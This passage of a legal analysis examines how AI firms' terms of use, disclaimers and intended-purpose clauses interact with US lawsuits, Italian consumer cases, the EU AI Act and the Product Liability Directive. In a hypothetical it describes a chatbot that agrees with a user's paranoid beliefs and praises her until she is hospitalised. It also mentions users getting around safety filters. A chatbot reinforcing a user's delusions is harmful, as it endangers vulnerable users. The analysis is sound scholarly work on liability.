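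OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the company also promised to keep improving its protections for children. These may be good answers to the charge that OpenAI neglected safety, but they are less relevant to the charge of deception, since a company can lead its industry and still advertise more safety than it provides. No ruling on the eight suits has been reported.

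### Pieces Technologies and the error rate

Texas had applied the same law to a much more precise claim two years earlier. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals.

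Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. The settlement required the company, for five years, to explain how it calculated any accuracy figure it advertised or have an independent auditor support the figure. Pieces also had to inform customers of known or reasonably knowable harmful uses and misuses of its products. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the accuracy figure it had advertised was false.

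A duty to check would not have cured such a claim, because the advertised rate affects how carefully people check. Suppose a hospital produces 200,000 summaries a year. At the advertised rate, it should expect fewer than two severe errors, and a busy doctor might sensibly skim. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be 200, and skimming would be dangerous. A contract might require the doctor to review every summary, but the advertisement would have made that review seem almost pointless.

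The settlement also treats misuse differently from how OpenAI did in *Raine*. Texas required Pieces to warn customers about misuse that the company could reasonably discover.

### Copilot, "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant, were even blunter. They described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", warned that it could make mistakes and told people not to rely on it for important advice. Yet Microsoft's 2024 Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot had shown people using it to study organic chemistry and write code for a game.

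After the wording attracted attention in April 2026, Microsoft said that it was outdated, left over from when Copilot was a companion to the Bing search engine, and that it would change the text. The contradiction was narrower than some of the mockery implied, because the terms that called Copilot entertainment did not generally cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that the company sells to businesses for use in Word, Excel and other office software.

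In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed Microsoft's claim that between 67% and 75% of users were more productive with the business version of Copilot. It recommended that Microsoft drop or modify the claim, because the study behind it had measured only how productive people felt. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it.

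For the consumer version, the entertainment clause would have been a poor defence to a charge of deception. A student who saw the advertisement would not expect the contract to classify her chemistry revision as entertainment. The clause might even have hurt Microsoft by suggesting that the company did not stand behind the uses it promoted. Microsoft's explanation in April could also help an injured user, because the company accepted that the wording no longer fitted the way people used Copilot. That made it harder to argue that serious use was unforeseeable.

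Even if it deletes the phrase, a company that advertises an assistant for study or work but tells users not to rely on it for anything important still has to explain what they are supposed to use it for.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

In the American suits, the states object mostly to what the companies promised. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, instead opened an investigation into the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations, meaning false or invented answers. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the provisions at issue as Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which prohibit unfair commercial practices, including misleading statements and omissions.

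DeepSeek's terms discussed the risk of hallucination, but only in English. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that the company offered to translate them into Italian. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported in January that the Italian authority ended the case after making this and other commitments binding.

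In April the Italian Competition Authority (2026) described the outcome of the DeepSeek case alongside two similar cases, against Mistral and the Turkish operator of the chatbot service NOVA AI. The companies added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows, with links to more information. Before people registered or paid, the companies also had to warn them that output might be unreliable and that they should verify it. DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, and the authority accepted that current technology cannot prevent them entirely.

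The authority closed all three cases without finding that anyone had broken the law, and PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that the authority imposed no fines. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines. The cases are therefore good evidence of what one regulator wants users to see, but they do not establish that the earlier warnings were unlawful.

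A permanent warning in the user's own language is better than a clause in an English contract. But it is still a general warning, and the experiment by Bo and colleagues suggests that these do little to help people tell good answers from bad ones. DeepSeek's promise to work on the errors themselves may do more for users who never read the warning.

### When the law requires the warning

Florida and Italy both want companies to warn users more clearly, but an order for better warnings may make some of their residents' later injury claims harder to win. The company could tell a court that the user saw a prominent notice in her own language, in a form that a regulator had accepted. That would be a stronger argument against reasonable reliance than a sentence buried in the terms.

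A warning does not necessarily excuse the harm. Under the *Restatement* on products liability, compliance with a safety regulation is evidence, but not proof, that a product is not defective. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The drug's label, approved by the Food and Drug Administration, warned of gangrene from this kind of accident. A jury still found the label inadequate because it did not rule out the riskier method of injection, and the Supreme Court held that federal approval did not bar her claim.

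Legislators can choose a different result. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), a case over a smoker's death from lung cancer, the Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette warnings blocked claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings. Her family could still sue over false statements and broken promises. The companies' protection came from an express clause in the law that displaced certain state rules, not from the warning alone.

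The Italian commitments contain no comparable immunity. The EU directive behind Italy's rules on unfair commercial practices leaves contract law and product safety rules in place, and separate EU law limits what a company can exclude through its terms. In an injury case, the new line beneath DeepSeek's chat window could therefore be evidence that the user was careless, but it should not by itself defeat the claim.

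## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

The Italian authority acted against DeepSeek under general consumer law. The EU also has an AI-specific law, the AI Act of 2024, which imposes safety duties before anyone is hurt. Most of these duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what the company says it is for. An intended-use clause can therefore help determine which rules the company has to follow.

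The Act divides duties between *providers*, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an employer that uses ChatGPT at work is a deployer. The definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so the woman who asked a chatbot about methotrexate would be neither, and the Act does not require her to check anything.

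### The two definitions

The European Commission's official copy of *Article 3* defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider chooses this purpose, but the contract alone does not determine it, because the definition is based on what the provider says in its instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A company that forbids a use in its terms but advertises it has given conflicting accounts of its system's purpose.

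*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The term doesn't imply that anyone behaved badly. Suppose a provider sells a tool for ranking job applicants and states that a recruiter must read every application. A recruiter with 800 applications and one afternoon to review them will probably read the top 20 and reject the rest. That breaks the stated conditions of use, but it is easy to foresee.

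The reference to other systems covers misuse that no person chose. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's calendar might pass a batch of CVs to a chatbot and prompt it to select candidates for interview.

### What providers of high-risk systems must do about misuse

Three articles of the Act use the definitions of both intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. One of them, Article 9, requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks of using the system for its intended purpose, evaluate the risks of both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after the system goes on sale, and adopt measures to address the risks.

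Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This resembles the American *Restatement* rule that a warning can't replace a reasonable safer design. The provider of the ranking tool could, for instance, hide each applicant's score until the recruiter has opened the file. If such a change were feasible and effective, a line asking recruiters to read everything would not be enough. According to the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction), however, providers need not give a system extra training specifically to address foreseeable misuse.

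Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the foreseeable misuse that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That is much more than "Output may not always be accurate", and more than Pandit and colleagues found in any of the chatbot terms they examined. But these instructions are for deployers, so a rejected job applicant may never see them.

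Article 14 concerns human oversight, which user-judgement disclaimers are also meant to secure. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it and reduce the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The Act thus treats over-reliance as something the provider has to plan for, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* wanted Tesla to plan for inattentive drivers.

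### How excluding a use can remove the duty

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. The second is when the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The listed uses include choosing among job applicants.

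If the provider of a general chatbot that can rank CVs presents it as a recruitment tool, the chatbot is high-risk, and Article 9 requires the provider to manage the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse. If the provider instead excludes recruitment, it is no longer part of the intended purpose, and an employer who ranks CVs with the chatbot anyway is misusing it. The provider could easily have foreseen this, but foreseeable misuse does not count when a system is classified under Annex III, so the chatbot is not high-risk. Because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, the exclusion leaves the provider with no duty under that article to consider the misuse.

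The same clause has much less effect when a system is already high-risk. A provider that forbids employers to use its CV-ranking tool for dismissals must still evaluate the risk that some will.

Annex III would not cover many of the harms in the American lawsuits, whatever the terms said. It does not list companionship or ordinary medical advice. It lists emotion recognition, but only when the system works from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as facial expressions or typing rhythm. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the analysis of emotion in typed text as an example that does not use biometric data. By that reasoning, inferring a teenager's despair from the words of his messages would not make a character on Character.AI high-risk.

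Providers of other chatbots still have some duties. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and providers of most chatbots must make clear that the chatbot is an AI. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health and safety. None of these duties requires the provider of an ordinary chatbot to assess each foreseeable misuse.

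### A ban that does not depend on intended purpose

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

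The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account when it chooses safeguards, whether or not the system is high-risk. It must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The recitals list usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, along with filters and training the system to refuse. But the safeguards must reliably prevent the result of misuse, so an image generator protected only by a sentence in its terms would almost certainly fail this requirement.

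Under the recitals, providers should also expect some users to get around their safeguards. If a user can defeat a filter with a few changes of wording, the provider can't blame the resulting images entirely on the user. In *Raine*, by contrast, OpenAI argued in its defence that the user had evaded its safety measures.

The EU could have written Article 9 in the same way. One can reasonably argue against doing so, because the ban concerns a narrow and severe harm, while people can misuse a general chatbot in thousands of ways, most of them minor. But under the current wording, much depends on how authorities interpret "intended purpose".

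### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Paragraphs 10 to 14, on intended purpose, would make it much harder for a company to avoid the high-risk rules with a clause in its terms.

Paragraph 10 repeats the two definitions and confirms that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe their intended uses clearly enough to leave "no ambiguity". If a system is meant for many contexts, the provider should describe them so that it is clear whether any would make the system high-risk.

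Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems that the provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting their use or excluding high-risk uses. The intended purpose of such a system "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly if those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system would then be high-risk even if the provider had never mentioned a high-risk use.

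The paragraph also treats "merely asserting" an exclusion of such uses, for example in the terms of service, as insufficient if the company's examples, positioning or overall presentation promote them. Limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". This is close to the American test of net impression.

Paragraph 13 leaves the first assessment to the provider, under the supervision of public authorities. The provider must make it before putting the system on the market. If the provider misclassifies a system, an authority can order it to comply, and can fine it if the misclassification was meant to get round the rules. Paragraph 14 lists the ways somebody else can become the provider, which Article 25 covers.

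Requiring users to check the output would not help the company either. The European Commission states later in the draft that a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be a reason to treat a system as low-risk. A duty to check therefore has almost no effect on classification under the draft, although it can reduce a claimant's damages under American law.

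### Testing the draft on a chatbot for recruiters

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chatbot in the EU. Its website shows a manager uploading 200 CVs and asking for the ten best candidates. Like OpenAI's US terms, its terms forbid users to make employment decisions with the output. They also tell users to check every answer.

Annex III covers systems for analysing job applications and evaluating candidates, and the website shows these uses. The ban in the terms contradicts the website, so under paragraph 12 it does not remove recruitment from the intended purpose. The duty to check does not take the system out of the high-risk category either, because in the draft's example of a high-risk ranking tool, recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations.

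The company could try the exemptions in Article 6(3), under which a system listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or only prepares for an assessment. Choosing ten people out of 200 is none of these. The exemptions are also unavailable to systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict how someone will perform at work. The chatbot would therefore be high-risk.

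A different advertisement could change the result. The draft gives these examples of employment tools:

| Use | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Writing a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | On the list, but exempt |
| Writing a job description and choosing the qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Scheduling interviews | On the list, but exempt |
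| Helping an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy | Not on the list |

The examples work well for software with a single function, but a general chatbot can do all five tasks. Since the Act classifies systems and not conversations, promoting the first use could make the whole chatbot high-risk. The company might do better to sell a separate recruitment product with proper controls and keep recruitment out of everything it publishes about the general version. The draft allows this if the two products are genuinely separable.

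Vague advertising is harder to assess. Florida's complaint describes a tamale business that uses ChatGPT for human resources, which may or may not include choosing whom to hire. In Europe, that ambiguity would count against the provider under paragraph 11.

Stating no purpose is also risky for a company, and none of the terms that Pandit and colleagues examined stated one. If a company's other materials are equally open-ended and its prohibitions do not cover the uses in Annex III, its chatbot would be deemed high-risk under paragraph 12.

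The draft is weakest against a company that consistently excludes a use but does nothing to prevent it. For example, a company could write "not for recruitment" on every web page, advertisement and contract while its chatbot ranks CVs for anyone who asks. Paragraph 12 requires the company to describe its limits, not to build them into the system, so the company could stay outside the high-risk rules while knowing that thousands of employers ignore the exclusion. However, an authority might argue that a chatbot that readily ranks CVs is itself part of the "overall presentation".

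### Objections and a precedent from medical devices

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It thinks this "may set a high bar", because many companies promote such systems for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Its statement that the user defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose system is less convincing, because the Act gives that role to the provider, and a user who changes the purpose may become a provider.

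Businesses also objected to the timetable. According to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 EU-based companies were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules. The Commission had missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, so the companies had good reason to complain that they could not prepare. Their complaint about timing does not show that paragraph 12 is wrong.

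A company challenging paragraph 12 could start with the Act's wording. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers uses the provider has specified, and the Act separately defines foreseeable uses outside that purpose. The draft partly merges the two by treating a feasible and foreseeable use as intended. This is also hard to reconcile with Article 25, which assumes that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk until somebody repurposes them.

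*Brain Products v. BioSemi* (2012), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, would support this challenge. BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales because ActiveTwo was not certified as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The court held that equipment for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, the court reasoned, sports equipment that measures how organs function would need medical certification for no good reason.

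Although the judgment interpreted an older law on medical devices rather than the AI Act, the current Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, and it too refers to promotional and sales materials. The case is a strong argument against classifying a chatbot by what it can do. It is little help to a company whose advertising contradicts its terms, because the court did not hold that a maker can disown a purpose it promotes. The rule in paragraph 12 on contradictory exclusions is therefore more likely to survive than the rule there on systems whose providers say nothing.

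The precedent also matters directly to medical chatbots, which can become high-risk through the product route. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice decided that software that used a patient's data to detect excessive doses was a medical device. A company that promoted its chatbot for checking a patient's methotrexate dose would have trouble distinguishing that case. Such software usually needs an independent assessment, and that requirement would make the chatbot high-risk under the AI Act. But a company that kept medical uses out of all its materials could rely on *Brain Products*, even if its chatbot answered the same question.

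The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026. As of early December, there was no report that they had been adopted. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it should record its reasons.

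### Article 25: when the user becomes the provider

A clear exclusion benefits the original provider more definitely under Article 25, which sets out who is responsible after someone changes a system. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on that system, substantially modifies it, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

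The original provider normally still has to help its successor. Under the 2026 amendments, this can include supplying technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In the 2024 text, such a statement exempted it from handing over documentation, and the amendments extend the exemption to cooperation in general.

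The exception is worded slightly oddly, because it says that "this paragraph" does not apply, and the same paragraph contains the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a company that included a clear exclusion would remain responsible for the repurposed system. The legislators can't have meant that, since the rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents.

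CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* illustrates the danger for users with a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The employer may then have changed the intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A lawyer at William Fry calls these provisions potentially a "massive time bomb".

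The comparison is fair for a small employer. It would have to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation and assess whether the system complies with the Act, while Microsoft could refuse to supply the information the employer needs. The employer would then have to stop screening CVs with Copilot, which may be the best outcome. But it has to know about the clause first, and the studies of how people read online terms suggest that many employees won't know about it.

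Paragraph 12 of the draft could shift responsibility back to Microsoft. If Microsoft promoted Copilot for screening CVs despite the ban, Copilot would already be high-risk, and the employer would not have changed its purpose. Microsoft would be the provider and the employer only a deployer. An employer under investigation would therefore want to keep copies of the advertising that persuaded it to buy Copilot. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could specify how clear an exclusion has to be.

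### When the rules apply

Most of this is not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for systems on the Annex III list apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

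The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and most of its other rules since 2 August 2026. The ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which explain how to meet the Act's requirements. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Until the others are ready, providers have little official guidance on how much misuse they must foresee or how thoroughly they must test for it.

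### Comparison with the American misuse defence

American courts also ask whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, but they do so when a defendant raises misuse as a defence to a claim over an injury that has already happened. The AI Act requires some providers to look for foreseeable misuse in advance.

| | EU AI Act | American misuse doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Who must foresee the misuse? | The provider of a high-risk system | The maker of any product that causes an injury |
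| When does the question arise? | Before the system goes on the market and throughout its life | After the injury, usually in a lawsuit |
| What follows if the misuse is foreseeable? | The provider must evaluate the risk, reduce it and describe it in the instructions | The misuse does not excuse the maker, but it may reduce the damages |
| What does forbidding the use achieve? | It may keep the system out of the high-risk rules, if all the company's materials agree | It does not make the use unforeseeable |
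| Who enforces the standard? | The EU's AI Office or national authorities | Injured people and their families, through the courts |
| Does the victim receive money? | No, though authorities can fine the company | Yes, if the claim succeeds |

The European standard covers fewer companies than the American one but demands more of them, since a provider can breach it even if nobody is hurt. A conversation about suicide is a foreseeable use of a general chatbot in both Europe and the United States. In California, that foreseeability weakens OpenAI's misuse defence, but Article 9 of the AI Act would not apply unless the chatbot was high-risk for some other reason. An intended-use clause therefore helps a company more when a European authority classifies its system than when an American jury considers an injury.

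A company that evaluates foreseeable misuse for the EU creates a written record of what it expected people to do with its product. If the same product later injures someone in the United States, the injured person's lawyers could use that record to challenge an argument that the misuse was unforeseeable.

Which authority enforces the Act will depend on who built the system. The Commission's AI Office will generally supervise systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities will supervise most other systems and the employers who use them. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the Act's 2024 text allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

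None of that money goes to people the system harmed. A rejected job applicant can complain to an authority. If the system was high-risk and the employer relied on its output, she can usually also demand an explanation of its role in the decision. People seeking compensation have to use other laws, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

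## The EU Product Liability Directive: a ban on excluding liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new EU rules on compensation for defective products. Article 15 requires member states to ensure that no contract term limits or excludes a manufacturer's liability to the person its product injured. National law may not limit that liability either, for example by capping damages.

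The Directive sets out what member states' own laws must contain. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, which could matter for a service like ChatGPT that dates from 2022. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an update that substantially modifies software makes it a new product from the date of the update. A company would probably call each new model a routine improvement, and a claimant would reply that it changed the risks.

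### A product, and an injury that counts

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot goes on sale in Germany in February 2027. A teacher there subscribes and talks to it every night for six months about her fear that colleagues are plotting against her. The chatbot agrees, finds patterns in the colleagues' emails and praises her for noticing them. She stops sleeping, and in August a hospital admits her with a psychotic episode. She loses €16,000 in pay and spends €4,000 on treatment, and a court values her suffering at €20,000, for a total of €40,000.

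In its terms, the company forbids using the chatbot for emotional support or mental health advice. It also warns that output may be wrong, tells users to check it, offers the service "as is" and caps its liability at €100.

The teacher first has to show that the chatbot is a product. The Directive's definition of a product includes software, whereas American courts are still arguing about whether a chatbot qualifies, as *Garcia* showed. The recitals name AI systems, and they cover both software that runs on the company's servers and software on the user's device. A free version would also count, as long as the company supplied it commercially.

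The Directive does not apply to services as such, however, and it does not define where online software ends and a service begins. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who uses the software. The institute, an independent research body, likens this to the difference between driving your own car and taking a taxi. It would consider who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts and who first checks the results. The teacher did all of these things, so the chatbot is a product under this test. The institute reaches the same conclusion about a companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to attempt suicide. It calls the test tentative, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

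Under the last part of the test, a user-judgement disclaimer could help the teacher bring the chatbot under strict liability. By telling users to check every answer, the company provides evidence that the users, and not the company, are using the software.

The Directive must also cover her type of injury. It covers death, personal injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the recitals, a psychological injury must affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment, and a medical professional must certify it. The teacher's hospital records should be enough. A user who felt lonely or anxious after months of conversation but had no diagnosis would have no claim under the Directive, even if national law compensated such distress in other cases.

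### Is a forbidden use still foreseeable?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it doesn't matter that the teacher herself trusted the chatbot completely. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

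A court can consider the ban on emotional support because it is part of the product's presentation and instructions, but the ban does not make that use unforeseeable. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a machine operator who loses concentration or by children. Unlike the AI Act, the Directive has no high-risk category that a company can avoid by excluding a use.

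A company that bans emotional support must have realised that people will look for it, and in this example the chatbot never refused to give it. The company could still argue that six months of nightly conversation on a forbidden subject is nothing like a moment's inattention. That would be a fair point if the chatbot had refused and the teacher had worked hard to get round its refusals.

The recitals also state that a warning "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The word "otherwise" leaves the company room to argue that its product was not defective in the first place. Peanut butter, for example, is not defective, and its label tells people with allergies what they are buying. The company might say that its warnings similarly told the public what to expect from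 a chatbot. The European Law Institute accepts that the Directive does not entirely resolve the question of warnings.

The teacher would reply that people may expect a chatbot to make mistakes but not to reinforce a user's delusions for six months. She may not have to identify the fault in the code or describe a safer design, as claimants in many American states must. According to the institute, the court could consider only how the software behaved and whether the public could reasonably expect it not to pose that risk. Lawyers disagree about whether courts may also weigh a product's benefits against its risks, and the Court of Justice has yet to decide. If they may, the company will point to the many people the chatbot helps.

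Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it would not help the company to say that nobody programmed the chatbot to encourage delusions. The teacher, however, could not prove a defect merely by showing that the company released a safer model in September.

### How the claimant can prove it

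The teacher has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. This would be very difficult without the company's records, so Article 9 lets her request evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. She might ask for the company's tests of how the chatbot responds to paranoid users. The court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The company can request evidence too, and will probably want her earlier medical records.

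Article 10 then allows several presumptions, all of which the company may try to rebut:

| What the teacher shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The chatbot was defective |
| The chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The chatbot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury | The chatbot was defective |
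| The chatbot was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of injury | The defect caused her illness |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption could be the most useful to her because, under the recitals, she would not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst, one of the European Law Institute report's main authors, calls the provision a "loose cannon", since nobody can be sure what judges in each country will make of it (Bertuzzi, 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*).

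An intended-use clause cannot limit what the company owes if a claimant succeeds, but it may make her case harder to prove through its effect on the presumption about safety rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may count as mandatory safety rules once they apply. If the clause keeps a chatbot out of the high-risk category, however, the claimant cannot use a breach of those duties to establish a defect.

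Causation will probably remain the hardest part. The company will argue that she was already becoming ill and would have had the episode anyway. Reports of other users who became delusional after similar conversations would help her, because the recitals base the presumption of causation for typical injuries mainly on similar cases. National law determines what kind of causal link is enough. Claims over suicide will be even harder, since the user's own act comes between the output and the death.

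The company would also have a defence if it could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Its ban on emotional support would make that hard to argue. As long as it can update the chatbot, it can't avoid liability by showing that a software update introduced the defect after launch.

### What is left of the terms

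If the teacher proves her case, the company's clauses have these effects:

| Clause | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| "As is" | Cannot exclude liability |
| €100 cap | Cannot limit damages |
| Ban on emotional support | Does not bar the claim, but may be evidence about the presentation of the product and her own fault |
| Warning that output may be wrong | Cannot make a defective chatbot safe, but may be evidence on the same two points |
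| Duty to check output | Does not transfer liability, but ignoring it may count as fault |

The clauses in the last three rows still matter because Article 13 allows a court to reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

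To establish fault, the company would have to show that the teacher was careless about her own safety and that this contributed to her illness. Breaking the terms would not automatically be enough. The company's case would be weak if she had never read the ban, and much stronger if the chatbot had repeatedly displayed a message that it was unsuitable for people with paranoid thoughts, or if she had switched off a safety setting. Her sister's advice to stop using it could also matter, but the court would have to consider when she became too ill to judge such advice. If the court put 25% of the blame on her, her €40,000 would fall to €30,000, and the €100 cap would not affect the calculation.

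Under Article 13, however, other people's mistakes do not reduce what the company owes the injured person. If a friend had also encouraged the teacher's beliefs, the company would still owe the teacher the full amount, though it might be able to recover some of it from the friend. This rule would have made a large difference in *Benavides*, because the driver's failure to supervise Autopilot would not have reduced what Tesla owed the two bystanders.

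### Losses of money

The Directive does not cover *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they lead to damage that it does cover. It compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, so a business cannot claim for its own losses.

The man who spent $40,000 on an invention because a chatbot kept praising it would therefore have no claim under the Directive if he lived in Munich. He might have one if the conversations had first caused a recognised psychiatric illness that led him to spend the money. The Directive covers all material losses that result from an injury, and he could argue that these include the spending.

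Software agents make this gap more important because they can spend money themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive does not prevent this. But if an agent deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer could claim the cost of restoring them, because the Directive covers the destruction of data not used for work.

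### Wrong advice: the *Krone* case

The recitals also exclude information, which reflects an earlier case about a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

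The reader sued the publisher, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the newspaper was a defective product. *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that it was not, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. The mistake did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use, so strict liability did not apply to the publisher, the printer or the author. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

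A chatbot company can argue that its output is information too. The woman who took methotrexate daily was injured because she believed a wrong sentence, just like the woman with the horseradish. The software ran properly, but the text it displayed was wrong. The recitals support this reading, since they exclude "the content of digital files, such as media files or e-books". It would also seem strange for a company to be strictly liable for a sentence that a book publisher could print without that risk.

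The European Law Institute takes the opposite view, that the chatbot produced the error, so the error is a failure of the software. It illustrates this with variations on the horseradish case. *Krone* protects a social media platform that merely displays a user's post with the wrong time. It does not apply if the platform's AI writes the recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, or if faulty training makes the AI show only the one incorrect recipe among many correct ones.

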